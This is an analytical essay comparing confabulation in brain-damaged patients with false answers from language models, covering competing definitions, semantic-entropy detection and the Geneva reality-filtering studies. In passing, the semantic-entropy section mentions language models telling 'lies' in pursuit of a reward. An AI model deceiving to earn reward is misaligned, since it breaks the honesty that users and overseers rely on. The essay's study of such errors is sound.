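# Human confabulation as a model for language model hallucination

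## Confabulating patients and false answers from language models

Confabulation is a symptom, best known in people with brain damage, in which a person makes false or unfounded statements without realising it and without meaning to deceive. Doctors have described it since the nineteenth century. Since 2023, some writers have used the word for a fault of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which sometimes produce fluent, confident text that is false or unsupported. This fault is usually called hallucination, although the word doesn't imply perception here. How much the comparison explains about language models depends on how confabulation works in patients.

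Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a patient with poor memory after damage to his frontal lobes. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he answers four months, though it has been thirty years. When asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also false. His answer about the length of his marriage is a primary confabulation. The adoption story is a secondary confabulation, a further false claim that defends the earlier one against a challenge.

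Henry is almost certainly HW, a 61-year-old man whose answers in a 1987 interview match Henry's. Moscovitch prints a long extract from the interview in *Confabulation*. HW believed he had been married for four months, and laughed at his own arithmetic ("Not bad for 4 months!"). When the interviewer told him that his records showed more than thirty years of marriage, he said that this did not sound more reasonable and that he really did believe in the four months. Under further questioning, he described an earlier wife from two years before, then a first wedding at the age of fifty (which does not fit the two years), then a divorce. When the interviewer asked whether he was Catholic, he said he was, and explained that the first marriage had been invalid. Each new answer dealt with the last question but created another inconsistency. HW agreed that his story was "a little strange" but went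 on believing it.

Bortolotti and Moscovitch differ slightly over what HW was doing. Bortolotti thinks HW fills the gaps in his knowledge of his past with hypotheses that seem plausible to him. Moscovitch thinks this describes only the secondary confabulations. In his view, HW's answer of four months filled no gap and served no purpose, and HW was honestly answering a question. The difference matters here because the gap-filling account of confabulation was later applied to AI.

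A false answer from a language model can look much the same on paper. In *ai hallucinations*, his collected posts on the subject for the news site Techdirt, Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had cited court cases that an AI system had made up. The lawyers then filed a corrected brief, which contained more fake cases. A brief does not record what anybody typed to a model, so we can't tell whether this followed Henry's pattern of invention, challenge and more invention. The later fakes may have come from a fresh request that didn't challenge the model, whereas Henry invented his adopted children only because somebody asked about the four months. The incident does establish that a model can produce text that looks just like a legal citation but refers to no real case.

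### The clinical conditions

Most of the clinical evidence comes from four groups of patients.

Korsakoff syndrome is a lasting amnesia caused mainly by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). Chronic alcoholism is the best-known cause, but malnutrition or prolonged vomiting can also lead to it. It often follows Wernicke encephalopathy, an acute illness whose classic signs are confusion, unsteady movement and weak eye muscles. According to *Confabulation*, a clinical review in Psychiatric Times, Korsakoff patients confabulate mostly about their own lives, and more often in reply to a question or memory test (provoked confabulation) than without prompting (spontaneous confabulation). The confabulation usually stops in the chronic stage while the amnesia remains, so memory loss alone is not enough to cause it.

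An aneurysm is a pouch that forms where the wall of a blood vessel has stretched (Schnider, 2003). The anterior communicating artery joins two larger arteries at the front of the brain and helps to supply the underside of the frontal lobes near the midline. Spontaneous confabulation is more common after an aneurysm there bursts than in other neurological conditions. HW had a haemorrhage near this artery. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* describes a retired psychiatrist, hospitalised after such a rupture, who was convinced that she worked at the clinic. She acted on this false belief as well as stating it, repeatedly walking out of her therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see.

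Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own neurological deficit. A patient paralysed on one side may insist that nothing is wrong with the affected limb and claim to do things that require it. Moscovitch also mentions people blinded by damage to the visual cortex who say they see well and describe in detail a person who is not in the room.

In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two hemispheres, to treat epilepsy. Afterwards, the hemisphere that speaks may have no information about why the other one acted, but the patient gives a reason anyway. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga attributes these invented reasons to a "left-hemisphere interpreter". *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts his view that the interpreter operates in everyone and that the surgery only makes it visible. Neither the split-brain condition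 nor anosognosia is primarily a memory disorder, so "false memory" is too narrow a definition of confabulation.

### What a language model does

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the model until the tokens that actually came next tend to get high probabilities. To write an answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a question x is therefore a product:

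P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

This quantity does not measure truth. True statements score well on it only to the extent that they are also likely continuations, which they very often are. This is why models get so much right, and also why a wrong answer can be worded in the same way as a right one.

Language models usually choose each token by sampling, which is a random draw that favours the more probable tokens. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a less probable token. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, note that a higher temperature gives more varied output and a greater risk of error. Because of sampling, one model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) gives the example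 of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes correctly named the G12C form of a protein called KRAS and sometimes incorrectly named the G12D form.

A language model trained only to predict the next token continues documents. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Post-training also shapes abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* repeats the common explanation that models give false answers because training rewards fluent answers more than well-judged abstention.

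Confabulating patients mostly do not share language models' inability to leave a question unanswered. Moscovitch says that the most common error among his confabulating patients is to give no answer at all. He gave four of them a test in which single words serve as prompts for a personal memory or a historical event. One could not produce any response, and she was also the one who confabulated least in daily life. Moscovitch attributes her silence to a failure to search her memory, which is different from searching, finding nothing and saying so.

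### How the word reached AI

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in amnesic patients in the 1880s (1889, according to Psychiatric Times). Clinicians have disagreed about its definition ever since. Some have classed it as an extreme form of lying. Others prefer "honest lying", a phrase Psychiatric Times traces to Moscovitch (1989), because the patient does not intend to deceive. The choice affects patients. The Psychiatric Times review opens with a 73-year-old nursing-home resident whose carers called him "a liar and a troublemaker" because he told false stories about the staff. He had suffered a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery two years earlier, and the review attributes his stories to the damage.

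In the 1990s Stephen Thaler used "confabulation" for a pattern of activity in an artificial neural network that matches nothing the network has learned, but that usage stayed fairly obscure. The current usage owes more to Benj Edwards, a technology journalist, who proposed the word in the spring of 2023 as a better one than "hallucination" for the factual errors of language models. Some accounts date the proposal to March, and his long article on the subject for Ars Technica came out in early April (Willison, 2023). Edwards reasoned that a person who confabulates has a gap in memory, which the brain fills convincingly and with no intention to deceive, and that a language model does something similar with missing information. Moscovitch rejects this gap-filling account for primary confabulation.

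In November 2023, Smith, Greaves and Panch drew on medical definitions in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* to argue that "confabulation" is a more accurate term than "hallucination" for language models' false answers. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Language models have no sensory experiences, so they cannot mistake one for reality. Smith, Greaves and Panch describe confabulation as producing incorrect narrative details without recognising them as incorrect. They also draw an analogy with the left hemisphere of the brain. They concede that "confabulation" is the less familiar and less vivid word.

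Their objection to "hallucination" is sound, but their case for "confabulation" is weaker. They count it as an advantage that the word does not imply consciousness or subjective experience. That may be true, but saying that someone fails to recognise an error suggests there is someone who might have recognised it, and "not intended to deceive" is an odd defence of a system that may have no intentions. "Confabulation" no longer implies that the model perceives things, but it does imply that the model believes them. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject both words, as well as "bullshitting", because they argue that none of these mental metaphors helps anyone understand the mistakes.

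Engineers have given the word conflicting technical senses. In the paper with the sotorasib example, a confabulation is an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists however the model is run. The sotorasib answer is a confabulation under the first definition but not the second, because sampling again can correct it. A detection rate for "confabulations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

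### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that language models confabulate may be making any of three claims, and they need separate support.

The most modest claim is that "confabulation" is a better label than "hallucination". This claim is about usage, so it is right if "confabulation" misleads readers less, and it could be right even if models and patients had nothing else in common. De Boer and colleagues, for example, use "confabulation" for errors in written answers and keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems that transcribe words nobody spoke, since those systems at least have a sound signal to misread.

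A stronger claim is that patients and models make the same kind of assertion, one that is ill-grounded (it lacks adequate evidence or comes from an unreliable process) but is not a lie. This claim doesn't require the assertions to have the same causes. Bortolotti calls Henry's answers sincere because he reports what he believes. If a language model believes nothing, its output may still be ill-grounded and free of deceit, but the same is true of a misprinted timetable, and nobody says that a timetable confabulates. Anyone making the claim must therefore explain either what takes the place of Henry's belief in a model or why this kind of assertion doesn't require belief.

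*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim, that Korsakoff confabulation and model hallucination share a mechanism. It calls the parallel "not metaphorical" but formal, and supports this with a table of matching properties. The matches are loose. One row pairs the patient's belief in the memory with the fluency and confidence of the model's output, though a text can be fluent whether or not anyone believes it. Another gives damage to the hippocampus as the root cause in Korsakoff patients, whereas Psychiatric Times places the typical damage in the mammillary bodies and parts of the thalamus. De Boer and colleagues hold instead that the likeness lies in observable behaviour and that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

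The choice of label is a matter of usage. Evidence can bear on the claims about assertion and mechanism, but evidence for one does not automatically support the other. Two different processes can both produce sincere falsehoods. A patient and a model might also both give a poor answer because some check is missing, even though only the patient believes the answer. A shared mechanism would matter more in practice, because findings about either could then guide work on the other. If only the behaviour is similar, a treatment's success in patients is no particular reason to expect its counterpart to help a model.

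## Competing definitions of confabulation

In the *Introduction* to a collection on confabulation, Hirstein admits that the term has "no orthodox, problem-free definition". Clinicians and philosophers have proposed at least four, and AI researchers have since added others.

True confabulations, which philosophers call "veridical confabulations", separate the definitions better than any other kind of case. They are claims that come from the same faulty source as a patient's false ones but are right by luck. Suppose someone asks a Korsakoff patient what day of the week it is, and he correctly says Tuesday. He got the day wrong the last four times, and he confabulates about other things. Hirstein thinks we may still want to call this answer a confabulation.

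### False memory

The traditional definition treats a confabulation as a false report of a memory. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, quotes two early versions. Talland defined confabulation as a "false verbal statement about facts". Berlyne defined it as a "falsification of memory occurring in clear consciousness" (which excludes delirium) in someone with an organic dementia. *Confabulation and conversation* says Berlyne's definition specified amnesia rather than dementia. It argues against tying the word to a single condition, since people with delusions and even healthy people confabulate.

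Hirstein finds exceptions to every part of the traditional definition. A confabulation need not be verbal. In one study, patients with one hemisphere temporarily disabled pointed to fabric samples to show which texture they had felt, and the researchers counted some of this pointing as confabulation. A confabulation also need not concern memory, since people who deny that they are paralyzed can be confabulating. But if the memory requirement is dropped, leaving only "a false claim without intent to deceive", the definition is too broad because it includes every honest mistake.

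A definition that requires confabulations to be false separates cases that have the same cause. Suppose two patients guess the day by the same faulty process and one happens to be right. Under this definition, only the patient who is wrong has confabulated. Michaelian concludes that the definition should not require falsity, since one process can produce both true and false results.

The best defence of the traditional definition is practical. Michaelian (2018), in *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining*, grants that confabulations are usually false, so the definition may be "good enough" for most clinical purposes. That seems right for a patient describing his week, because an invented account will almost never match what happened. The defence is weaker when there are few possible answers. A blind guess is right one time in seven for the day of the week and one time in four on a four-option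 exam question. Much of the testing of language models uses short questions of this kind, so lucky guesses are a bigger problem there than in the clinic.

### Ill-grounded claims

Hirstein's own definition, first published in 2005, drops both falsity and memory. He calls it epistemic, meaning that it concerns a person's grounds for what she claims. She confabulates that p (where p is any statement) if and only if she meets six conditions:

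1. She claims that p. Pointing and drawing count as claims.
2. She believes p. This is what makes her sincere.
3. Her thought that p is ill-grounded. In patients, this is the result of damage to memory or perception.
4. She doesn't know that it is ill-grounded. The processes that normally check thoughts have failed to reject this one.
5. She should know that it is ill-grounded. If her checking processes worked properly, she would not make the claim.
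6. She is confident that p.

The Tuesday patient can meet all six criteria, so the definition allows for confabulations that are true. It also covers denials of paralysis and the invented reasons of split-brain patients. According to *Faultless ignorance* (2009), this breadth is attractive because confabulation occurs in many conditions, probably with different neural bases, and no single theory explains how it arises. A definition based on surface features doesn't need such a theory. *Epistemic definitions of delusion and confabulation* suggests that only epistemic definitions capture the general phenomenon, but *Faultless ignorance* finds that the existing ones do not give sufficient conditions.

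Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, considers ill-groundedness the most serious weakness of Hirstein's definition, because genuine memories can be ill-grounded too. Jill knows that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. As a practical joke, her friends show her plausible evidence that it happened in 1964. She can't rule this out, so on most theories of justification her belief that it happened in 1963 is no longer justified, yet she still remembers the right year. Michaelian (2018) suggests a possible reply for Hirstein. Remembering could give a belief some initial justification, which later evidence may override, while confabulating gives it none. This would distinguish Jill, whose belief was well grounded at first, from the Tuesday patient, whose belief never was.

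I find no equally clean answer for "should know".

Bernecker objects that people can't be obliged to know what they have no way of finding out. His example is a 1977 experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair on the far right, explained the choice by its knit or sheerness, and denied that position had influenced them. They had no introspective access to the real cause, so it seems wrong to say they should have known it. Adding "under normal conditions" doesn't help, because healthy people in normal conditions often can't detect their own biases.

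Hirstein can reply that his "should" refers to function, as in "a heart should pump", and not to duty. This would answer Bernecker's objection, but the people choosing stockings had properly working brains, so they would no longer count as confabulating. Hirstein himself insists that normal people confabulate. The functional reading also requires a standard for working properly. For a language model, the standard might be predicting text or answering questions correctly, and a false answer can meet the first standard while failing the second. The belief condition excludes any system that has no beliefs.

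### No dependence on the past

Bernecker's alternative, a causal theory, covers only confabulation about memory. It holds that a person confabulates when her apparent memory of something does not counterfactually depend on her past representation of it. This means she is confabulating if her apparent memory would be the same even if she had represented the event differently at the time, or if she never represented the event at all.

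He takes an example of a true confabulation from the philosophers Martin and Deutscher. Kent has a car accident, and a second accident soon afterwards erases his memory of it. A hypnotist then makes him believe he was in an accident at a certain time and place, and by coincidence the description fits the first one. Kent's belief is true, but his experience of the accident did nothing to produce it.

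Another of Bernecker's cases shows that a causal connection alone is not enough for remembering. Jane is depressed, and her memory turns every friendly encounter into an unfriendly one. Jennifer was unfriendly to her, and Jane later seems to remember this correctly. The meeting helped to cause her apparent memory, but she would have seemed to remember unfriendliness however Jennifer had behaved. Jane is therefore not remembering, because her apparent memory is accurate only by luck.

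Michaelian's main objection in 2016 was that a causal theory can't tell relearning from true confabulation. In his example, a man forgets an event, reads about it in his diary, and then takes himself to remember it. Like Kent's, his apparent memory is accurate but doesn't come from a surviving trace of the event, yet he made nothing up. Bernecker replies that relearning involves acquiring the information again, which confabulation does not, and that people who relearn something don't usually think they are remembering it. The second point is weak, since the man in Michaelian's example does think he is remembering. The first is better, and in 2018 Michaelian conceded that Bernecker's defence partly succeeds.

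Bernecker's theory may also be hard to test, because no clinician can rerun a patient's past to see whether the patient's memories would change. Bernecker answers that Michaelian's rival theory relies on hypothetical cases too, and that experiments that manipulate one thing and observe another can be evidence of dependence. Language models are easier to test because a developer could, at least in principle, change a fact in the training text, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes.

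### An unreliable process

Michaelian defines confabulation as whatever episodic memory (memory for events in one's own life) produces when it functions unreliably, even if the result is accurate. A reliable system tends to produce mostly accurate representations under normal conditions, though it can still produce a run of inaccurate ones by chance. Michaelian calls an inaccurate result from a reliable system misremembering.

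Michaelian's clinical example is SD, a patient with a severe head injury. When asked what he had done the day before, SD said he had won a running race and received a piece of meat, "which was put on my right knee". SD had been a runner and had once injured his right knee in a race. SD's memory system had combined pieces of different events in a way that was unlikely to produce anything true. Michaelian would still call the result a confabulation even if it had happened to match the previous day.

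This account belongs to the simulation theory of memory, which holds that remembering is a reliable way of imagining the past and does not require a causal link to the remembered event. Bernecker's strongest objection is that the theory does not explain why memories match events so often if nothing connects the two. Michaelian replies that the theory only denies that the link is always necessary. Information from the event usually does contribute to the memory, and knowledge of other events and of the world constrains the rest. This is a fair answer, but it means that much of memory's reliability may come from the link that Bernecker considers essential.

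Bernecker also offers a counterexample, boundary extension, in which people remember seeing more of a scene than they were shown. What they add is usually accurate, and he treats this as confabulation by a reliable process. This conflicts with his classification earlier in the same paper, where he lists boundary extension among the processes that preserve truth in genuine memory and confabulation among those that don't.

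Michaelian's account is the easiest of the four to apply to a machine. He compares a reliable memory to a reliable coffee machine, which tends to make drinkable coffee. A memory system's reliability doesn't imply that anyone is justified in believing its output, just as the coffee machine's reliability doesn't imply that anyone ought to drink the coffee. But it is hard to decide which process to assess. A language model might answer nearly every question about capital cities correctly and hardly any about minor officials. Its answer about an obscure mayor comes from a reliable process if we count all its answers, but from an unreliable one if we count only those about minor officials.

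### Wrong and arbitrary

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with details such as the random seed. They exclude answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a common misconception, systematic failures of reasoning, and "lies" told in pursuit of a reward. In their view, these errors look similar but have different causes.

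Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. The method samples several answers to one question (ten, in the main experiments) and sorts them into clusters. Two answers go in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. If P(c) is the probability of a meaning c, then

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

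The full method calculates P(c) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of samples in each cluster.

Suppose that ten answers fall into three meanings, with five, three and two answers. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible score, even if they all repeat the same misconception.

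Semantic entropy can also give false alarms. When asked about the launch of a television service, a model sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method treated these compatible answers as different in meaning and flagged a confabulation. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the method scored 0.79 at separating wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.69. The wrong answers in this test included consistent errors, which the method isn't designed to catch, so it may be better at detecting confabulations than 0.79 suggests.

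### Wrong however the question is put

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, which Yarin Gal also co-wrote, defines the word very differently. The test is to ask a model a question in its original form and then in many equivalent rewordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. The error is a confabulation if every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, even if the answers differ from one another. If the original answer is wrong but any variant produces the right one, the error is a "semantic illusion". That name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know it was Noah.

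The definitions lead to opposite conclusions about the sotorasib example. For Farquhar and colleagues, the model's incorrect answer, G12D, is a confabulation because it alternates with the correct one, G12C. Under the later definition, the same variation means that the answer is not a confabulation. If the model first answers G12D and another run gives G12C, the error is a semantic illusion. If it first answers G12C, there is no hallucination.

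*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* treats one correct answer as a sign that the model can access the relevant knowledge, but a correct answer can also be a lucky guess. If a model knows nothing about a question and has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly each time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 30 independent guesses is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The test would almost always classify this model as having accessible knowledge when it has none. Real rewordings are not independent guesses, but luck is still a concern because, for the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of 30 rewordings produced a correct answer from one model and 13% from the other. The researchers checked that the rewordings gave no hints, but that doesn't exclude luck.

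The distinction helps predict which errors can be corrected. Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only about 4% of the confabulations. Some of that gap could arise because questions that are easy to guess are also easy to correct. The labels also depend on the instructions given to the model. Confabulations made up 36% of the errors when the instructions asked only for an answer, and 4% when one of them invited the model to say "I don't know".

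### Six definitions applied to four outputs

To apply the clinical and philosophical definitions to a language model, the table omits the requirement of a brain disease and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the model believes its answers and is confident of them. The training text stands in for past experience in Bernecker's theory, and the process in Michaelian's theory is answering similar questions.

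Only two of the six definitions count the stable misconception as a confabulation. Hirstein's probably excludes it because a person who repeats an error found in many books has some grounds for it. Bernecker's excludes it because the answer depends on the training text. Michaelian treats accurate earlier experience as a background condition for reliability, so a sound process that receives false material can still be reliable. But *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* treats the stable misconception as a standard case of confabulation, as long as no rewording of the question corrects it.

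Three of the six definitions, those of Hirstein, Bernecker and Michaelian, count a lucky guess as a confabulation. The traditional definition and both AI definitions exclude it because they require a wrong answer. Under these definitions, a model that guesses well can appear to confabulate less without being any better grounded.

| Definition | Wrong answer that varies | Stable misconception from training data | Lucky correct guess | Wrong answer, but right when reworded |
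|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ill-grounded claim | Yes, if the model should know better | Probably not | Yes, if the model should know better | Yes, if the model should know better |
| No dependence on the past | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Unreliable process | Yes | No, if the process is otherwise sound | Yes | Yes, if most wordings fail |
| Wrong and arbitrary | Yes | No | No | Yes, though resampling alone may miss it |
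| Wrong however the question is put | Only if no variant is right or uncertain | Yes | No | No |

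## How memory disorders produce confabulation

The gap-filling account doesn't easily explain why damaged memory produces confabulations, because many patients have gaps in memory but don't invent anything to fill them, or at least don't take their inventions seriously enough to act on them.

*Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) reports tests on 29 patients in Geneva with severe amnesia, defined as recalling very few words of a list after a long delay. Two of them were 63-year-old men with a burst aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery and damage to the left orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eye sockets. One man acted on false beliefs about his situation and scored 8 out of 20 on questions about himself, the place, the date and his reason for being there. The other did not act on false beliefs and scored 17. Both men had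 severe amnesia, so having it can't explain the difference between them. The damage may well have differed in detail, since "left orbitofrontal" is a coarse label.

Ten of the 29 patients acted on false beliefs, but confabulated answers were more common. All 19 patients for whom Nahum and colleagues had questionnaire results gave at least one, whereas healthy people normally give none. Severe amnesia may therefore be nearly enough to cause an occasional false answer, but it is not enough to make a patient act on a false belief, for example by leaving the ward to go to work.

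### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Clinicians have made some version of this distinction since the early twentieth century. The neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman proposed an influential version in 1987. He compared the false details that patients with Korsakoff syndrome or Alzheimer-type dementia added when recalling a story with those that healthy people added after a long delay. The delay weakens healthy people's memory of the story without any brain damage. If they then make the same sort of mistake as the patients, the mistake needs no explanation beyond weak memory.

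Kopelman argued that provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a faulty memory. Spontaneous confabulation may require both amnesia and a frontal lobe problem. Psychiatric Times calls this idea the "dual-lesion" hypothesis.

A second fault, in the frontal lobes, would explain why amnesia alone is not enough to produce confabulation, but "frontal lobe problem" is a broad term. The most obvious candidate is a failure of executive functions, which include planning, switching between tasks and holding back a response. Nahum and colleagues report that earlier Geneva studies did not support this explanation. Among patients with similarly severe amnesia, those who acted on their confabulations did no worse on executive tests than those who did not, so if there is a second fault, ordinary executive tests mostly do not detect it.

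It is unclear how often each type of confabulation occurs in Korsakoff syndrome. According to Psychiatric Times, confabulation usually fades in the chronic stage. But Borsutzky, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008), in *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, interviewed 42 patients with long-term Korsakoff syndrome and found that they confabulated more than healthy people, mostly about events in their own lives. Because interviews use questions, they detect provoked confabulation. The two claims could both be true if spontaneous confabulation fades and provoked confabulation persists. The Geneva sample included only three Korsakoff patients, all tested within three months of falling ill, and two of them acted on false beliefs. Three patients on a rehabilitation ward are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is consistent with spontaneous confabulation occurring mainly in the early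 months.

### Four forms instead of two

Armin Schnider, the neurologist behind the Geneva studies, proposed in 2008 expanding Kopelman's two types of confabulation to four. Nahum and colleagues, including Schnider, then examined whether the four types occur together and what each is associated with. Their tests covered memory, executive functions and reality filtering, Schnider's name for a brain process that marks an activated memory as not belonging to the present.

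| Form | What counted as an instance | Patients affected | What went with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Wrong words in recalling a word list | 9 of 27 above the normal limit | Nothing that the researchers measured |
| Momentary confabulations | False answers to a questionnaire | 19 of 19 | Slow task switching, inventing answers about things that don't exist, one of two reality filtering tests |
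| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acting on false beliefs while disoriented | 10 of 29 | Failure on both reality filtering tests, poor delayed recall |
| Fantastic confabulation | Wildly implausible stories | 1 of 29 | Severe failure on most tests |

Intrusions and momentary confabulations would both count as "provoked" in the older scheme, but they were unrelated. A 58-year-old man whose brain had been short of oxygen gave 20 wrong words on the word-list test but invented nothing when the researchers asked him about people and places that don't exist. The one fantastic confabulator was a 34-year-old man who said that he was a spy, and that armed soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden the day before to kill him. He gave more confabulated answers to the questionnaire than anyone else (21) but only one wrong word on the word-list test. A rate of "provoked confabulation" from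 a word-list test therefore can't be used as a measure of how often patients give false answers in conversation.

The cause of intrusions remains unclear. An earlier Geneva study found more of them in patients with relatively good recall and verbal fluency, as though these patients were trying to recall more than they remembered. The 2012 study did not replicate this finding.

Most of the behaviourally spontaneous confabulators, the patients who acted on their false beliefs, were trying to do ordinary things. Five repeatedly tried to leave for work and one for the airport, and one woman kept preparing dinner for guests. Their actions are good evidence that they believed what they said, but the number of false answers a patient gave was a poor predictor of whether the patient would act on any. Of two Korsakoff patients of about fifty, both with brain shrinkage, one gave seven confabulated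 answers and acted on none of them, while the other gave only one but did act on false beliefs. This is evidence against treating spontaneous confabulation as a more severe form of provoked confabulation.

### How much is gap-filling?

A test for gap-filling needs questions that patients cannot know the answer to, so that any answer they give fills a gap. Nahum and colleagues mixed 15 questions about real people, places and rare words with 15 about made-up ones, such as "Who is princess Lolita?"

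Of the 25 patients who took this test, 20 never offered an explanation for a made-up item, and on average patients explained 0.6 of the 15 items. Patients who acted on their confabulations did not differ reliably from the rest, as earlier Geneva studies had also found. This agrees with Moscovitch's reading of HW.

Nahum and colleagues conclude that some momentary confabulations reflect a tendency to fill gaps, which partly supports the old idea. Patients who invented more answers about made-up items also gave more false answers to the main questionnaire (a correlation of 0.69). The researchers suggest that the tendency could come from embarrassment, a wish to improve on an unhappy situation, or an automatic process like the one that fills in the blind spot in vision.

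The correlation of 0.69 is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 15 patients had scores on both tests, and 11 of them had invented nothing about the made-up items. The man who thought he was a spy had the highest score on both. Without him, the correlation recalculated from the published scores drops to about 0.30, which could easily be chance with 14 patients.

The test may also be too easy to pass. Nobody expects to know every princess, so it is easy to answer "I don't know" when asked about Princess Lolita. Most people do expect to know what they did yesterday, so a patient might invent an answer to that question even after admitting ignorance about the princess. The results are therefore evidence against a general urge to answer every question, but weaker evidence about how patients handle gaps in memory of their own past.

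Another measure, from the trail making test, predicted false answers better. In this test, people first join numbers in order and then alternate between numbers and letters, and the extra time they take on the second part indicates how easily they switch. That extra time accounted for 70% of the variation in confabulated answers to the main questionnaire. With about twenty candidate measures and fewer than twenty patients, some high figures will turn up by luck, but several earlier studies had also linked false answers to executive failures. Predicting who would act on a false belief required the tests of reality filtering, and slow switching did not improve that prediction.

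### Reality filtering

Schnider starts from patients whose false beliefs were once true. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* describes a young lawyer with limbic encephalitis (an inflammation of brain regions involved in memory) who searched desperately for her files because she thought the court was expecting her. The habit and her memories of it were real, but on Schnider's account she lacked the sense that they did not apply to the present.

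His group designed a picture task to measure that sense:

1. The patient sees a long series of line drawings, some of which come up twice, and says for each one whether it has already appeared. Since every drawing is new at first, anything that looks familiar must be a repetition. This run tests ordinary learning and recognition.
2. About an hour later, the patient sees the same drawings in a different order.
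3. The instruction is now to ignore the first run and to report only repetitions within the second.

In the second run everything looks familiar, so familiarity is useless. The patient has to sense whether a drawing is familiar from a few minutes ago or from the earlier run. A false positive is a "yes" to a drawing that has not yet appeared in the current run. Schnider's group calculates a score for temporal context confusion (TCC) from the false positives (FP) and the correctly spotted repetitions (hits) in each run:

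TCC = FP₂ / Hits₂ − FP₁ / Hits₁

Suppose a patient spots 36 of the 40 repetitions in the first run and makes 4 false positives, a ratio of 0.11. In the second run he spots 32 and makes 20 false positives, a ratio of 0.63. His TCC is the difference, about 0.51. Subtracting the first ratio matters because a patient with a generally poor memory may make mistakes in both runs, and those mistakes should not count as confusion between the runs.

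In the 2012 study, patients who acted on their confabulations had an average TCC of 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the other amnesic patients. In earlier studies, every healthy person and every non-confabulating patient had scored below 0.3.

A patient can fail the second run in at least two ways. He might store the new run too weakly, so that old memories dominate by default, or he might store it well enough but be unable to suppress the old memories. Schnider's group tried to separate the two with a four-run version. Weak storage should cause missed repetitions, while poor suppression should cause false positives that increase from run to run. The false positives did increase, which is why Schnider describes the filter as working by exclusion. It signals that a memory does not belong to the present, and without that signal every memory feels current.

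Another test examines the same ability without requiring patients to remember pictures. The patient sees two faces and predicts which one will have a black disc on its nose. The disc stays with one face for several trials, then switches to the other without warning, and the patient should switch too. Learning that an expected outcome no longer follows is called extinction. The lawyer failed to do something similar each time no judge or colleague turned up. Patients who acted on their confabulations stayed with the old face after 74% of these switches, compared with 24% for the other patients.

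#### Before recognition

People with a working filter are not aware of using it. Healthy volunteers do the second run of the picture task about as quickly as the first and make very few errors, which suggests that they are not reasoning about when they saw each drawing. Scalp recordings support this. Most drawings evoke a negative voltage at the front of the head 200 to 300 milliseconds after they appear, but drawings that are familiar from the first run and new in the second do not. The difference between new and repeated drawings in the first run, which Schnider associates with recognition, appears only at 400 to 600 milliseconds. The brain seems to sort a memory as current or not current before the person consciously recognises it.

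This would explain why arguing with these patients doesn't help. By the time the lawyer thinks about her court appearance, it already feels like a present duty. Schnider adds that the brain stores the thought again in this form, so she may later remember the appearance as something that happened. But the recordings come from healthy people, and *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* calls its explanation of what goes wrong in patients hypothetical. Nobody has recorded the filter failing at 250 milliseconds in a patient who then acted on the resulting false belief.

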